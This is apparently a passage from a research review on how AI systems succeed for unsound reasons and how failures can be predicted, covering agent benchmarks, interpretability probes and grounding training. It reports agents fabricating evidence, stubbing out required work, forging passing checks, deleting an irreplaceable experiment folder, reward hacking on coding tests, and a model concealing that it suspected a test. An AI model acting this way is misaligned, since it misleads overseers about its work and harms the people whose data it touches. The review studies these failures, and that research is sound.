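The cleaning step had leaked the label. In a made-up example, class 1 waveforms have a τ₂ between 10 and 20, and class 2 waveforms have a τ₂ between 30 and 40. If the fitted curve has a τ₂ of 33, the waveform belongs to class 2. The network only has to recover τ₂, which the agent used to define the classes.

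The agent thought its result confirmed the original paper, which had also reported a gain of 28.8 points from this step. The match should have made the agent suspicious, because there was no reason to expect an invented data set to reproduce a published gain to one decimal place.

If the paper is right, the agent's conclusion that cleaning up the input matters most will hold for real waveforms too, even though the agent's experiment isn't evidence for it. The trained classifier is more likely to fail on them, because real classes may overlap or differ in ways that the formula doesn't capture. That prediction is an inference, since the agent's score came from its own artificial data.

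Fei and colleagues found success "for the wrong reason" in 43.8% of the 800 runs. That is a percentage of all runs, including ones that scored badly, so it is not the ungrounded share. Even the waveform run earned only 0.63 out of 1. An AI agent that could inspect files and run code judged the runs. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, about 85% of the problems the agent reported were real, and it found about 81% of the problems the experts had found. These are averages over 45 kinds of problem, so its accuracy on this kind may be quite different.

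Agents can also invent evidence. In a history task, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed to have cross-checked its results against two catalogues of passages, one with 30 items and one with 14. Its files contained no such catalogues, but an automatic scorer gave the report full marks.

When an agent submits a program, reading the code can give a much more specific forecast than a general label such as "right for the wrong reason". The last column below is a judgment based on the code Fei and colleagues describe.

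| Task | What the agent submitted | What a new problem would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to solve equations from examples | For one equation, a program that returns sin(πx), the solution given in the instructions | Cause failure unless the new solution is also sin(πx) |
| Learn how a simple model of the atmosphere behaves from noisy observations | The model's standard equations, with a key setting fixed at 8 unless the data clearly disagree | Cause failure if the equations change, but perhaps not if only the setting does |
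| Search for a good error-correction pattern for a quantum computer | A stored pattern, with the real search switched off | Cause failure if the stored pattern no longer fits, unless someone switches the search on |

All three submissions skip the work the task asked for, but they wouldn't all fail under the same change. The atmosphere program has a working estimate of the setting and overrides it when it is close to 8. An evaluator who knew only that the program had cheated would probably expect it to fail whenever the setting changed.

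### Coding problems seen in training

Leaked answers can also come from a model's training data. In SWE-bench, agents try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and tests check whether each fix works. The original fixes are public, so they may have been in the model's training data, and the model may reproduce one instead of working out what is wrong.

In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used selection of 500 of these problems, had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Exposure in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so it's impossible to tell from a score alone how much a model had memorized. Researchers still use the benchmark. Rahman, Kim and colleagues, for example, used it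 in their 2026 study of agent failures.

A remembered fix is usually a good one and may keep working for years. Memorisation is therefore a better reason to expect a lower score on faults the model has never seen than to expect that particular fix to fail. Measuring that drop would require new problems of similar difficulty, since an agent may also do worse on a newer benchmark if it is harder.

### What happens when the agent tries again

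The simplest test of an unsound success is to run the same task again. Cao and colleagues ran every task four times, which allows a rough comparison between models. For each model, dividing the share of tasks it solved all four times by its success rate gives the chance that, after one success, the other three attempts also succeed.

| Setting and model | Success rate | Corrupt share of successes | Chance that the other three attempts succeed |
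|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, GPT-5 | 79% | 27% | 73% |
| Shop, Mistral | 68% | 76% | 68% |
| Shop, Kimi | 61% | 56% | 51% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 27% | 73% |
| Airline, Kimi | 48% | 38% | 58% |
| Airline, Mistral | 40% | 78% | 45% |

On the airline tasks, models with more corrupt successes were less consistent. On the shop tasks, Mistral had more corrupt successes than Kimi but was more consistent. Ranking the models by ordinary success rate gives the correct order of consistency in both settings, so the corrupt share adds nothing here. Three models are too few to settle the question, and the corrupt share might still help predict which individual tasks will fail.

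Researchers could test that directly with the same data. For each model, they could take the tasks it succeeded on at least once and compare how often its other attempts succeeded after a clean success with how often they succeeded after a corrupt one. Cao and colleagues' main results don't include this comparison.

Some repeats would fail for reasons that have little to do with the agent. In one of GPT-5's airline runs, a simulated customer wanted to cancel a ticket that the rules didn't allow her to cancel. GPT-5 refused and offered her a new booking. She accepted, but her message also contained the signal that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 had no chance to make the booking. The database stayed unchanged and the run got full marks. With one more turn, GPT-5 would have made the booking, which the airline's policy permitted, and the run would have scored zero.

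In a more telling research run, Claude Opus 4.8 reported a "robust" energy difference of about 2 kcal/mol between two mirror-image forms, and the automatic scorer gave it full marks. But in its own review, the agent noted that individual energies varied by about 9 kcal/mol and that one random seed had given the wrong sign. A repeat with different seeds could easily have reversed the conclusion. Fei and colleagues ran each task only once with each combination of model and software, so their study can't show how often such results would be reproduced.

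### Changing the rules or the surroundings

An agent that has a rule wrong may succeed every time a task is repeated, because the conditions stay much the same, and fail only when the error affects a customer's case. Kimi, for example, told one customer that cancellation was free for 48 hours, although the airline's policy allowed only 24. A customer who cancels after 10 hours would get the right result either way. If Kimi consistently applies the 48-hour period, it would probably wrongly refund a customer who cancels after 30 hours.

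That forecast is precise, and a few new customers would be enough to test it. Researchers could also change the written policy and see whether agents that had misdescribed the old rule are more likely to ignore the new one. Neither customer service study did this. The CoinRun agent ran to the right even when the coin was elsewhere, which shows that an agent's success can depend on a regularity in its environment. However, its designers had deliberately built in that regularity.

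Rahman, Kim and colleagues offer indirect evidence that an agent's environment affects whether it recovers from mistakes. In software engineering, agents reasoned past their first mistake without noticing it in 76% of cases, but they still solved the task 72% of the time. The researchers attribute this to error messages and failing tests, which exposed mistakes the agents had missed. Agents that operated computers noticed their mistakes more often but solved the task only 19% of the time, apparently because they got less useful feedback.

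So a coding agent's success may depend as much on good tests as on the agent. If the same agent worked on a project with few tests, more of its mistakes would probably remain. But the two groups of agents did different kinds of work, so the difference between 72% and 19% doesn't measure the effect of removing tests.

### How mistakes spread through a run

In a long run, an early mistake can affect more of the later steps. Rahman, Kim and colleagues tested AI judges on a benchmark called Traverse. Its human labelers counted a step as wrong only if the agent could have known better at the time and the step led away from any path to a solution. Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs that had a clear first mistake.

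Mistakes also clustered. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The researchers conclude that one mistake makes the next far more likely.

Differences in difficulty between runs could produce much the same numbers. Suppose that mistakes never cause other mistakes, but 90% of steps come from easy runs with a 1% error rate and 10% come from hard runs with a 45% error rate. A step would then be wrong about 38% of the time after a wrong step and about 4% of the time after a correct one. Some separate evidence suggests that mistakes do spread. AI judges classed 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as new, but only 39% of those in the last third. They attributed the rest to earlier mistakes. However, two judges agreed only moderately on this classification.

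A mistake early in a run is a useful warning about the rest of that run. Someone reading only the end would often miss it, because the last step looked correct in 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs. Traverse's labels alone can't show whether the 30.5% of runs that succeeded despite a mistake are more likely to fail next time.

Some successful runs had already done damage that the score ignored. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks. The build worked, so the run counted as solved. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs, including failed ones, and judged 75% of these actions irreversible. They also found agents that faked success, for example by forging a passing check, mostly in open-ended tasks with no automatic test. (Rewarding agents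 for passing a test could make this worse, if it teaches them to game the test.)

### Warnings before a robot fails

Some studies come closer to a real forecast by changing an agent's surroundings and looking for signs of coming failure. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) does this with OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. In a simulator, OpenVLA completed 57 of 100 attempts at five tasks with normal images, but only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of each image.

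They recorded activity inside the model at every step and trained a simple classifier to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. With the rectangle in place, the classifier's AUC was 0.972. A simpler warning sign, how much the model's actions varied when the image changed slightly, had an AUC of 0.496, which is no better than guessing.

The AUC of 0.972 is less impressive than it looks because the researchers calculated it only on attempts that failed. It measures how well the classifier can tell *when* a failing attempt is about to go wrong, not *whether* an attempt will fail. They also trained and tested the classifier on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, without retraining the classifier, the AUC fell to 0.689. When they changed the colours, no attempts failed, which is odd given that 43 failed with normal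 images, so this change couldn't test the warnings.

The classifier also doesn't test grounding, that is, whether an earlier success depended on the right part of the scene. It may have learned to recognise a degraded image or how far the task had progressed.

False alarms are another problem. Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold so that 95% of scores from normal runs fell below it, but the best version of the classifier still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt with normal images. The warnings were active only 2.63% of the time, and some may have been justified, because OpenVLA often failed with normal images too. Even so, stopping the robot at every warning would interrupt an average attempt about three times.

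## Predicting failure from a model's internal computation

Mahato and Ren's robot warnings came from activity inside the control model, but nobody knew what that activity represented. A more informative check would first establish how a model solves a task, then test whether it solves a new input the same way. Huang, Tao and colleagues built such a check for language models in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). It looks for intermediate results that the model works out on the way to its answer, whereas saliency maps and removal tests look for the parts of the input that matter.

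One of their tasks asks whether an item's price falls within a range. The obvious method makes two comparisons:

yes = (price > lower limit) and (price < upper limit)

Earlier research proposed that language models solve the task this way. To confirm this for a particular model, researchers have to find the internal activity that carries each comparison.

### Swapping an intermediate result

They do this with an interchange intervention, which copies part of the model's activity from one run into another. Suppose the model has answered these two questions correctly:

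| | Range | Price | Above lower limit? | Below upper limit? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | $8 to $12 | $6 | No | Yes | No |
| Donor | $5 to $10 | $7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers rerun the recipient question, but use the donor's activity in place of the activity they think carries the lower-limit comparison. If they have found the right activity, the model now has a "yes" for both comparisons and should answer "yes", even though $6 isn't between $8 and $12. If the replacement has this effect on many random pairs, that activity very probably carries the comparison.

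No single neuron has to hold the comparison, so a search procedure learns which combination of neurons to copy. If h is the list of activity values at one point in the network, the intervention is

new h = h(recipient) + P[h(donor) − h(recipient)]

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the learned combination. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, the lower-limit comparison was in roughly layers 8 to 10 and the upper-limit one in layers 11 and 12. Huang and colleagues also noticed that the model might skip the upper-limit comparison when the lower-limit one fails. That shortcut would be harmless, because a price below the lower limit is outside the range anyway.

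### Checking a new input

Now suppose the prices are in pounds, and the model says that £7 is between £5 and £10. If it used the two comparisons, its activity should contain a "yes" for the lower limit. The researchers copy that activity into k ordinary dollar questions like the recipient above, and count how often the answer changes as expected:

score = (1/k) × Σ [answer to question i after copying = expected answer]

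The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If nine of ten dollar questions switch to "yes", the score is 0.9. If only three do, the model probably didn't make the comparison properly in pounds, and its answer is more doubtful. The researchers then check the upper limit the same way. They call this method counterfactual simulation.

This method needs no examples of wrong answers, which helps when mistakes are rare, but it needs k extra runs for every answer. Value probing takes less computation. It trains a simple classifier to read the comparison's result directly from the same internal activity, and its score is the probability that the classifier gives to the most likely result. The theory is that an answer is more likely to be correct when the model's internal activity clearly indicates "yes" or "no".

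The expected answer can come from the new question or from the model's output. Working it out from the question requires solving the task, so only the second method would help when nobody knows the correct answer.

### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues also used four other tasks. The model had to identify which of two people in a sentence receives an object, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. They changed each task in two ways that kept the correct method the same but lowered the model's accuracy. They then measured how well each predictor separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each.

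The table shows the AUC for six of the ten shifts. "Confidence" is the probability the model gave its own answer, using the best version of this measure tested. The ordinary probe is a classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activity at the end of the question, regardless of what that activity does in the model.

| Shift | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
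|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| People: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities: prompt in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Exam: misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

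Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. On the original price questions, the ordinary probe was better, at 0.955 compared with 0.907. It had apparently learned to recognise something that correlated with correct answers when the prices were in dollars.

Rewording the task about two people lowered the model's accuracy the most, from 98% to 71%. In the original version, the model has to give the name that appears only once in a sentence about somebody giving an object away. In the new version, it reads a short story and has to say who probably received the object. The model's confidence had an AUC of 0.65 at best, and the ordinary probe scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Value probing reached 0.81. But a probe trained on "background" activity, which the known solution doesn't use, scored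 0.75, while the same kind of probe scored only 0.67 on activity that the solution does use. So activity with a causal role isn't always the better predictor.

The city task gives some idea of what happens as a shift gets larger. Each prompt began with two example cities from the same country. When both were in Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly changed, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC of 0.93. When both were in Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. The AUC for confidence dropped to 0.74, but the AUC for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

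### A check on new answers, not a forecast before release

This directly tests whether the right mechanism, and not just a record of right answers, goes with success after a shift. In most of these cases it did. However, the check runs on the shifted input, so it could flag a doubtful answer for a user as the model gives it. A developer couldn't use it before release to predict which answers will fail. That would require scoring the correct answers to the original questions and checking whether the low-scoring ones failed more often once the questions changed, which Huang and colleagues didn't do.

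Warnings would also be less reliable in use than in a test where half the answers are wrong. If a check caught 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flagged 20% of right ones, 80% of its flags would be correct in the balanced test. With the different currency sign, the model is right 91% of the time, so only about 28% of the flags would be correct.

The method also requires knowing how the model solves the task. For the price task, this is fully known, but a one-line program can give the right answer, so a warning that the model will fail is unnecessary. For the exam questions, the researchers knew only how models pick an option from a list, not how they recall law or solve algebra problems. On the original exam questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence (0.785 compared with 0.810). For cities, the gain was small when the prompt was in Japanese but large with the Suriname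 examples.

Even a correctly identified step may not help predict errors. Some activity in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes it easily whether or not it answers correctly. The scoring method also affects how well errors can be predicted. With the different currency sign, a version of counterfactual simulation that used the probabilities of the first words instead of comparing final answers had an AUC of only 0.62.

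### Code in another programming language

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tests both methods on code. Two open models wrote programs and then judged, with a single "yes" or "no", whether each program was correct. The models weren't very good at judging, with balanced accuracies between 57% and 74%. Campos et al. trained predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) to tell whether a verdict was right, then tested them on the same language and on the other two. The table shows the predictors' average AUCs.

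| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder-30B, same language | Qwen3-Coder-30B, new language | gpt-oss-20b, same language | gpt-oss-20b, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For Qwen3-Coder, value probing beat the best of the other kinds of predictor by about 0.04 on average in a new language. For gpt-oss, neither of the new methods was significantly ahead. Changing the type of problem hurt the predictors more than changing the language. Every predictor of Qwen3-Coder's verdicts that was trained on programming puzzles and tested on practical tasks that use software libraries scored between 0.45 and 0.49, which is worse than guessing.

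In this experiment, the copied activity carries the model's verdict rather than a step in a known solution. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying it produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but value probing there had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language. The researchers had found what the verdict depended on, but they couldn't tell from this whether the verdict was right, because a model can reliably act on a bad judgment.

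Much of the predictors' success came from recognising difficult problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on programs for the same problem, the AUC for Qwen3-Coder in a new language was about 0.62 with all three trained methods. They also trained probes to predict whether the program was correct. In the same language, a probe given only the problem, before the model wrote any code, scored 0.891, and one also given the program scored 0.886. The problem-only probe could help someone decide which problems to check, but it can't help them choose between two programs for the same problem. It therefore supports the claim about kinds of input much better than the claim about single examples.

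### Having the information without using it

A model may also have the right information and still answer wrongly. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models lists that paired eight nouns with eight actions, along with some random text, and asked for the action paired with one noun. When the models answered wrongly, a probe still identified the correct action from their activity about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice from the list.

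A model may be more likely to fail when a probe of its internal activity indicates one action and the model names another. A score based on this disagreement had an AUC 0.079 higher than the model's own confidence. When the researchers kept the probe fixed and changed the vocabulary, the type of distracting text or the amount of it, the average advantage over confidence across six models was 0.100. But on the original task, the spread of the model's answer probabilities did about as well as the disagreement score, and measuring it doesn't require access to the model's internal activity.

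Ravulapalli and colleagues also pushed the activity of eight models towards the action that the probe had detected. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average, which is good evidence that the probe had detected something the model could use. The push also turned 3% to 36% of correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model. The task is artificial, with one-word answers, so the disagreement score may not work as well on ordinary questions.

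### Probes can rely on cues too

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn a shortcut. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes trained to recognise true statements failed after changes as simple as adding "not". The probes may have learned features that merely correlated with truth in their training data.

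*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found a similar problem in probes trained on one task and used on another. They largely stopped separating right answers from wrong ones, particularly when the answers were long. New probes trained on the second task still worked, so the model's activity was still related to correctness, but in a different way. Longer reasoning can also make probes less accurate. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict success before the model started to answer. On gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.64, while a small neural network using the same activity had an AUC of 0.76.

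Researchers who look inside a model still need inputs on which the cue and the evidence disagree. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron becomes active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. It might represent "doctor", which would indicate bias, or "man", which would be a good reason for the choice. Nobody could tell which from that text, just as nobody could tell from the pictures of stars and moons whether a model used shape or position. Lee and colleagues assess four common families of interpretability methods, including probes, and conclude that none yet produces claims that can be proved wrong, reproduced and used for prediction.

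### What Anthropic uses

Some newer tools don't require researchers to propose a solution in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain information about the activity, though this training doesn't directly reward it for being true. Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Good behaviour that depends on being tested might not continue after release. But the audit findings are case studies, so they don't show how often such descriptions predict later failures.

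In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work with nearer-term benefits. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their traces may catch less. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. The team also investigates why Claude misbehaved in recent incidents, but that work explains failures after they happen instead of predicting them.

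## Training experiments: does correcting the evidence improve generalization

Most results so far come from observing whether trained models succeed or fail. If relying on the wrong evidence causes later failure, then a model trained to use the right evidence should drop less in performance when conditions change. Such an experiment can test the causal claim directly, as long as the training changes what the model relies on and doesn't help in some other way, a condition that has been hard to meet.

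Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tried the idea on small networks. A person marks the parts of each training input that shouldn't matter, and training penalises the network for responding to them:

loss = errors on the labels + λ × Σ (A × gradient)²

A is 1 for the marked parts and 0 for everything else. The gradient is the kind used in the simplest saliency maps, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. The full formula also has a standard penalty on large weights. They shrank the gradient on the wrong evidence instead of enlarging it on the right evidence, because a confident network can have a gradient near zero even on the evidence it uses.

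Their clearest example used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a randomly chosen corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. The network scored 96% on digits without squares but only 55% on this test. Penalising the gradient on the squares let it overcome the problem.

In another experiment, two rules solved the task equally well, one based on the corners of the picture and one on the top row. Ordinary training always produced the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant in 50 examples (0.2% of the data) made the network switch to the top-row rule, as long as every training batch included marked examples.

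Training can move a network from one kind of evidence to another, at least when somebody knows which kind is wrong. For cases where nobody knows, Ross and colleagues suggested training a series of networks and penalising each one for using the evidence that earlier ones relied on. An expert could then pick the network that relies on the best evidence.

### Looking at the right part of a picture

Later researchers applied similar methods to questions about images. Two of these methods, HINT and SCR, further train a model that already answers questions to make it more sensitive to the image regions people consider relevant. Both seemed to work very well on VQA-CPv2, where the usual answers differ between training and test, as they do in GQA-101k.

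*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested whether the improvement depended on the relevant regions. It repeated the training with inverted importance scores, so that the model learned to rely on irrelevant regions, and again with random scores. The base model was UpDn in every case.

| Extra training | Shifted test (VQA-CPv2) | Ordinary test (VQAv2) |
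|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, relevant regions | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random regions | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| SCR, relevant regions | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| SCR, random regions | 49.1% | 61.4% |

Which regions the model learned to look at made no detectable difference on the shifted test. The versions of each method also tended to get the same questions right and wrong, matching on about 90% or more of them.

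Shrestha and colleagues think the extra training helped by making the models forget the usual answers. To test this, they replaced the extra training with a crude penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. When they applied the penalty to just 1% of the data, accuracy on the shifted data rose to 48.9%, even though the penalty gave the models no information about where to look.

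They add that a grounded model should improve on the training data as well as the test data, which none of these did. That standard seems too strict, because a well-grounded model can do slightly worse on ordinary data, as the cue-light system did in the earlier arithmetic. The random regions are much stronger evidence against the methods than the lost accuracy is.

Models trained on the relevant regions were somewhat better grounded than those trained on irrelevant or random regions, but no more accurate after the shift. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as ungrounded if the region it was most sensitive to was not among the three most relevant ones. By this measure, 70% of correct answers from HINT and 80% from SCR were ungrounded after training on relevant regions, lower shares than for the other versions. Because so many correct answers were still ungrounded, the experiment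 doesn't show what a large improvement in grounding would do. Dembinsky and colleagues' clothing experiment, in which heatmaps improved far more than accuracy, has a similar limitation.

### When the relevant object is missing

In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) suggested that such disappointing results occur because the object detector often misses or misidentifies the relevant object. In their experiments with GQA, the detected objects included everything relevant for only about 30% of the training questions. If a question asks about a cow and the detector has labelled the cow as a rock, training the model to look there teaches it to answer "cow" when it sees a rock.

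The usual method makes this worse because it chooses target objects by position alone. It marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, compared with 2.6 when Reich and Schultz also required matching names and attributes.

They therefore added the missing objects to the training data and corrected the misidentified ones. For testing, they kept the detector's own output but selected the questions for which it had found everything relevant. The table shows UpDn's accuracy on the shifted questions that meet this condition, which make up about a quarter of the full shifted test.

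| Grounding method | Trained on the detector's output | Trained with objects supplied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| AttAlign | 55.3% | 66.2% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 68.8% |

With the objects supplied, all four methods helped, and VisFIS gained about 6 points. VisFIS combines several training goals and also trains on altered inputs that contain only the relevant or only the irrelevant objects. Accuracy on the ordinary test hardly changed, whereas the earlier methods had lowered it.

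Supplying the objects helped about as much as the best grounding method did. Without any instruction about where to look, UpDn improved from 55.9% to 62.5%, and its answers became better grounded by the three-run measure. A model apparently learns to use the relevant objects more often when it can reliably find them in its input.

The reply doesn't fully answer Shrestha and colleagues, because the results include no models trained on random regions with the objects supplied. The closest comparison is a version of VisFIS that chose its targets by position alone, so it included many irrelevant objects. It scored 66.4%, compared with 68.8% for the more precise version. This suggests the choice of target matters, though the less precise targets still produced more than half of the gain.

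The results also depend on the model and the data. With LXMERT, VisFIS gained about 3 points, SCR gained almost nothing, and HINT lost about 2. Reich and Schultz caution that VQA-HAT-CP, where people wrote the questions and the object annotations are much poorer, is ill suited to their method. Still, training with VisFIS on this data set more than doubled the percentage of answers that were grounded by their measure, from 8% to 19%, but left shifted accuracy at 28.6%.

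### Rewarding sound derivations

For language models, the closest equivalent is to reward a valid derivation as well as a correct answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* after finding solutions with "miracle steps", where a model suddenly wrote down the right answer after several confused attempts.

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had the answer before writing its solution. To check, they made it respond with no working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of flawed solution. Lucky guessing is unlikely to explain this, because many of the answers were large numbers or algebraic expressions. The researchers think memorisation is a likely contributor but acknowledge that the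 link is only a correlation. Problems with miracle steps might also be easier to answer without working.

If memorisation causes miracle steps, a model that depends on them should be less accurate on new problems, as should an agent that relies on remembered bug fixes.

Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each training problem, and a smaller model learned to use these schemes to score whole solutions from 0 to 10. They then trained two copies of a model with 4 billion parameters, one rewarded by this score and the other rewarded, as usual, for a correct final answer. They gave both copies 1,024 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

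| Share of problems solved at least once | Rewarded for answers | Rewarded for derivations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Correct answer and valid derivation | 26.7% | 62.6% |

Across the tests, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because the model wrote out more of its working, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

The second row of the table needs some caution, because Gemini also judged whether the derivations were valid. Mang and colleagues checked its verdicts against human ones and found no bias towards their own model. But with 1,024 attempts, even a judge that rarely makes mistakes can accept a flawed derivation. If a model reaches the right answer through 20 flawed derivations, and the judge independently accepts each with a probability of 10%, there is an 88% chance that it accepts at least one.

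The gain in the first row is large and doesn't depend on the judge. However, it is a gain on an ordinary mathematics test, so it doesn't show a smaller loss after a shift. The model may also have learned some of Gemini's mathematical knowledge from the marking schemes, which would help even if its derivations became no sounder. Testing both copies on problems written after the model was trained would check for memorisation more directly.

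### Combining answers and steps

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. The obvious way to use one is to add its scores to the reward for a correct answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a more cautious method that uses the scores only to decide which solutions to train on. This method generates extra solutions, discards correct ones with poorly rated steps, and rewards the rest by their final answers alone. The figures are averages over five mathematics tests.

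| Model | Before training | Answers only | Step scores added to reward | Step scores used as filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5% | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4% | 49.9% | 47.3% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.6% | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

Adding the scores to the reward made every model worse than training on answers alone. The models learned to write long, repetitive solutions full of steps that the scorer liked. Filtering gave the scorer less influence and improved accuracy by 2 to 3 points. (The last column gives the better of two versions of the filter. On Llama, the other version did slightly worse than training on answers alone.)

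In Ye and colleagues' experiment, rewarding answers alone seems to have done little harm, although they argue that it reinforces flawed reasoning. Claude found flaws in 26% of the 7B model's correct solutions before training. Afterwards, the share was 6% with filtering and 8% with rewards for answers alone, so training achieved most of the improvement without checking the steps.

A formula from their paper helps to explain this. If a share α of solutions have valid reasoning, and a flawed solution reaches the right answer with probability ε, then approximately

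accuracy = α + ε(1 − α)

An accuracy of 23.4% with 26% of correct answers flawed implies that α was about 17% and ε about 7%. If training on answers raises accuracy to 49.9% and ε stays the same, the flawed share falls to 8%, which matches the reported figure. The match is partly luck, since the two flawed shares may come from different questions. But when flawed reasoning rarely produces a correct answer, rewarding correct answers mostly rewards valid reasoning.

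Flawed derivations make up a much larger share of correct answers when the right answer is easy to reach without valid reasoning. If ε were 40%, about two thirds of the correct answers would be flawed at the same accuracy of 49.9%. Memorised answers, small sets of options and leaked results all raise ε, so correcting the derivations could help most in those cases.

A process reward model can also be unreliable when scoring models unlike the ones it learned from. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, used process reward models to guide seven language models as they answered, without further training. The guidance helped ordinary instruction-following models. It didn't help reasoning models, which write long traces with doubts and second attempts, and it sometimes made them worse. In one process reward model, 80% of the features used to assess reasoning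 responded to formatting, such as spaces and punctuation, instead of mathematics, so it had apparently learned a shortcut.

### Irrelevant traces that did no harm

All of these methods assume that better steps lead to better answers. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested that assumption by training small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace listed the squares that A\*, a standard search algorithm, examined while solving the maze, so a program could check every step exactly, without an AI judge.

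Models trained on correct traces for solving mazes often produced a correct path after an invalid trace. Other models were trained on traces from different mazes, so the steps had nothing to do with the problem. They did about as well as the first group on familiar kinds of maze and better on kinds they hadn't seen in training, such as open caves instead of narrow corridors.

Further training with rewards for correct paths improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar mazes. The traces didn't consistently become more valid, and sometimes became less valid as accuracy rose.

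This is strong evidence against using an invalid trace as a warning sign, at least for models like these. It is weaker evidence about grounding, because the models trained on irrelevant traces probably still gave grounded answers. The evidence for a path is the layout of the walls, and a model can hardly solve a large maze without using it. These models must have learned to get the path from the maze itself, much as Wang, Alazali and Zhong's arithmetic models learned to calculate directly from the question.

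The reason they did better on unfamiliar mazes is less clear. A model trained on correct traces may learn to depend on them, so an error in the trace for an unusual maze leads to a wrong answer. A model trained on irrelevant traces would be less likely to learn this dependence, because the traces don't help it predict the answer.

### Correct answers that taught a bad habit

In some settings the content of a trace does matter. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. A model can pass that test only by cheating, such as by writing code that returns the expected output for that one input. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that meant cheating, and it cheated 28% of the time.

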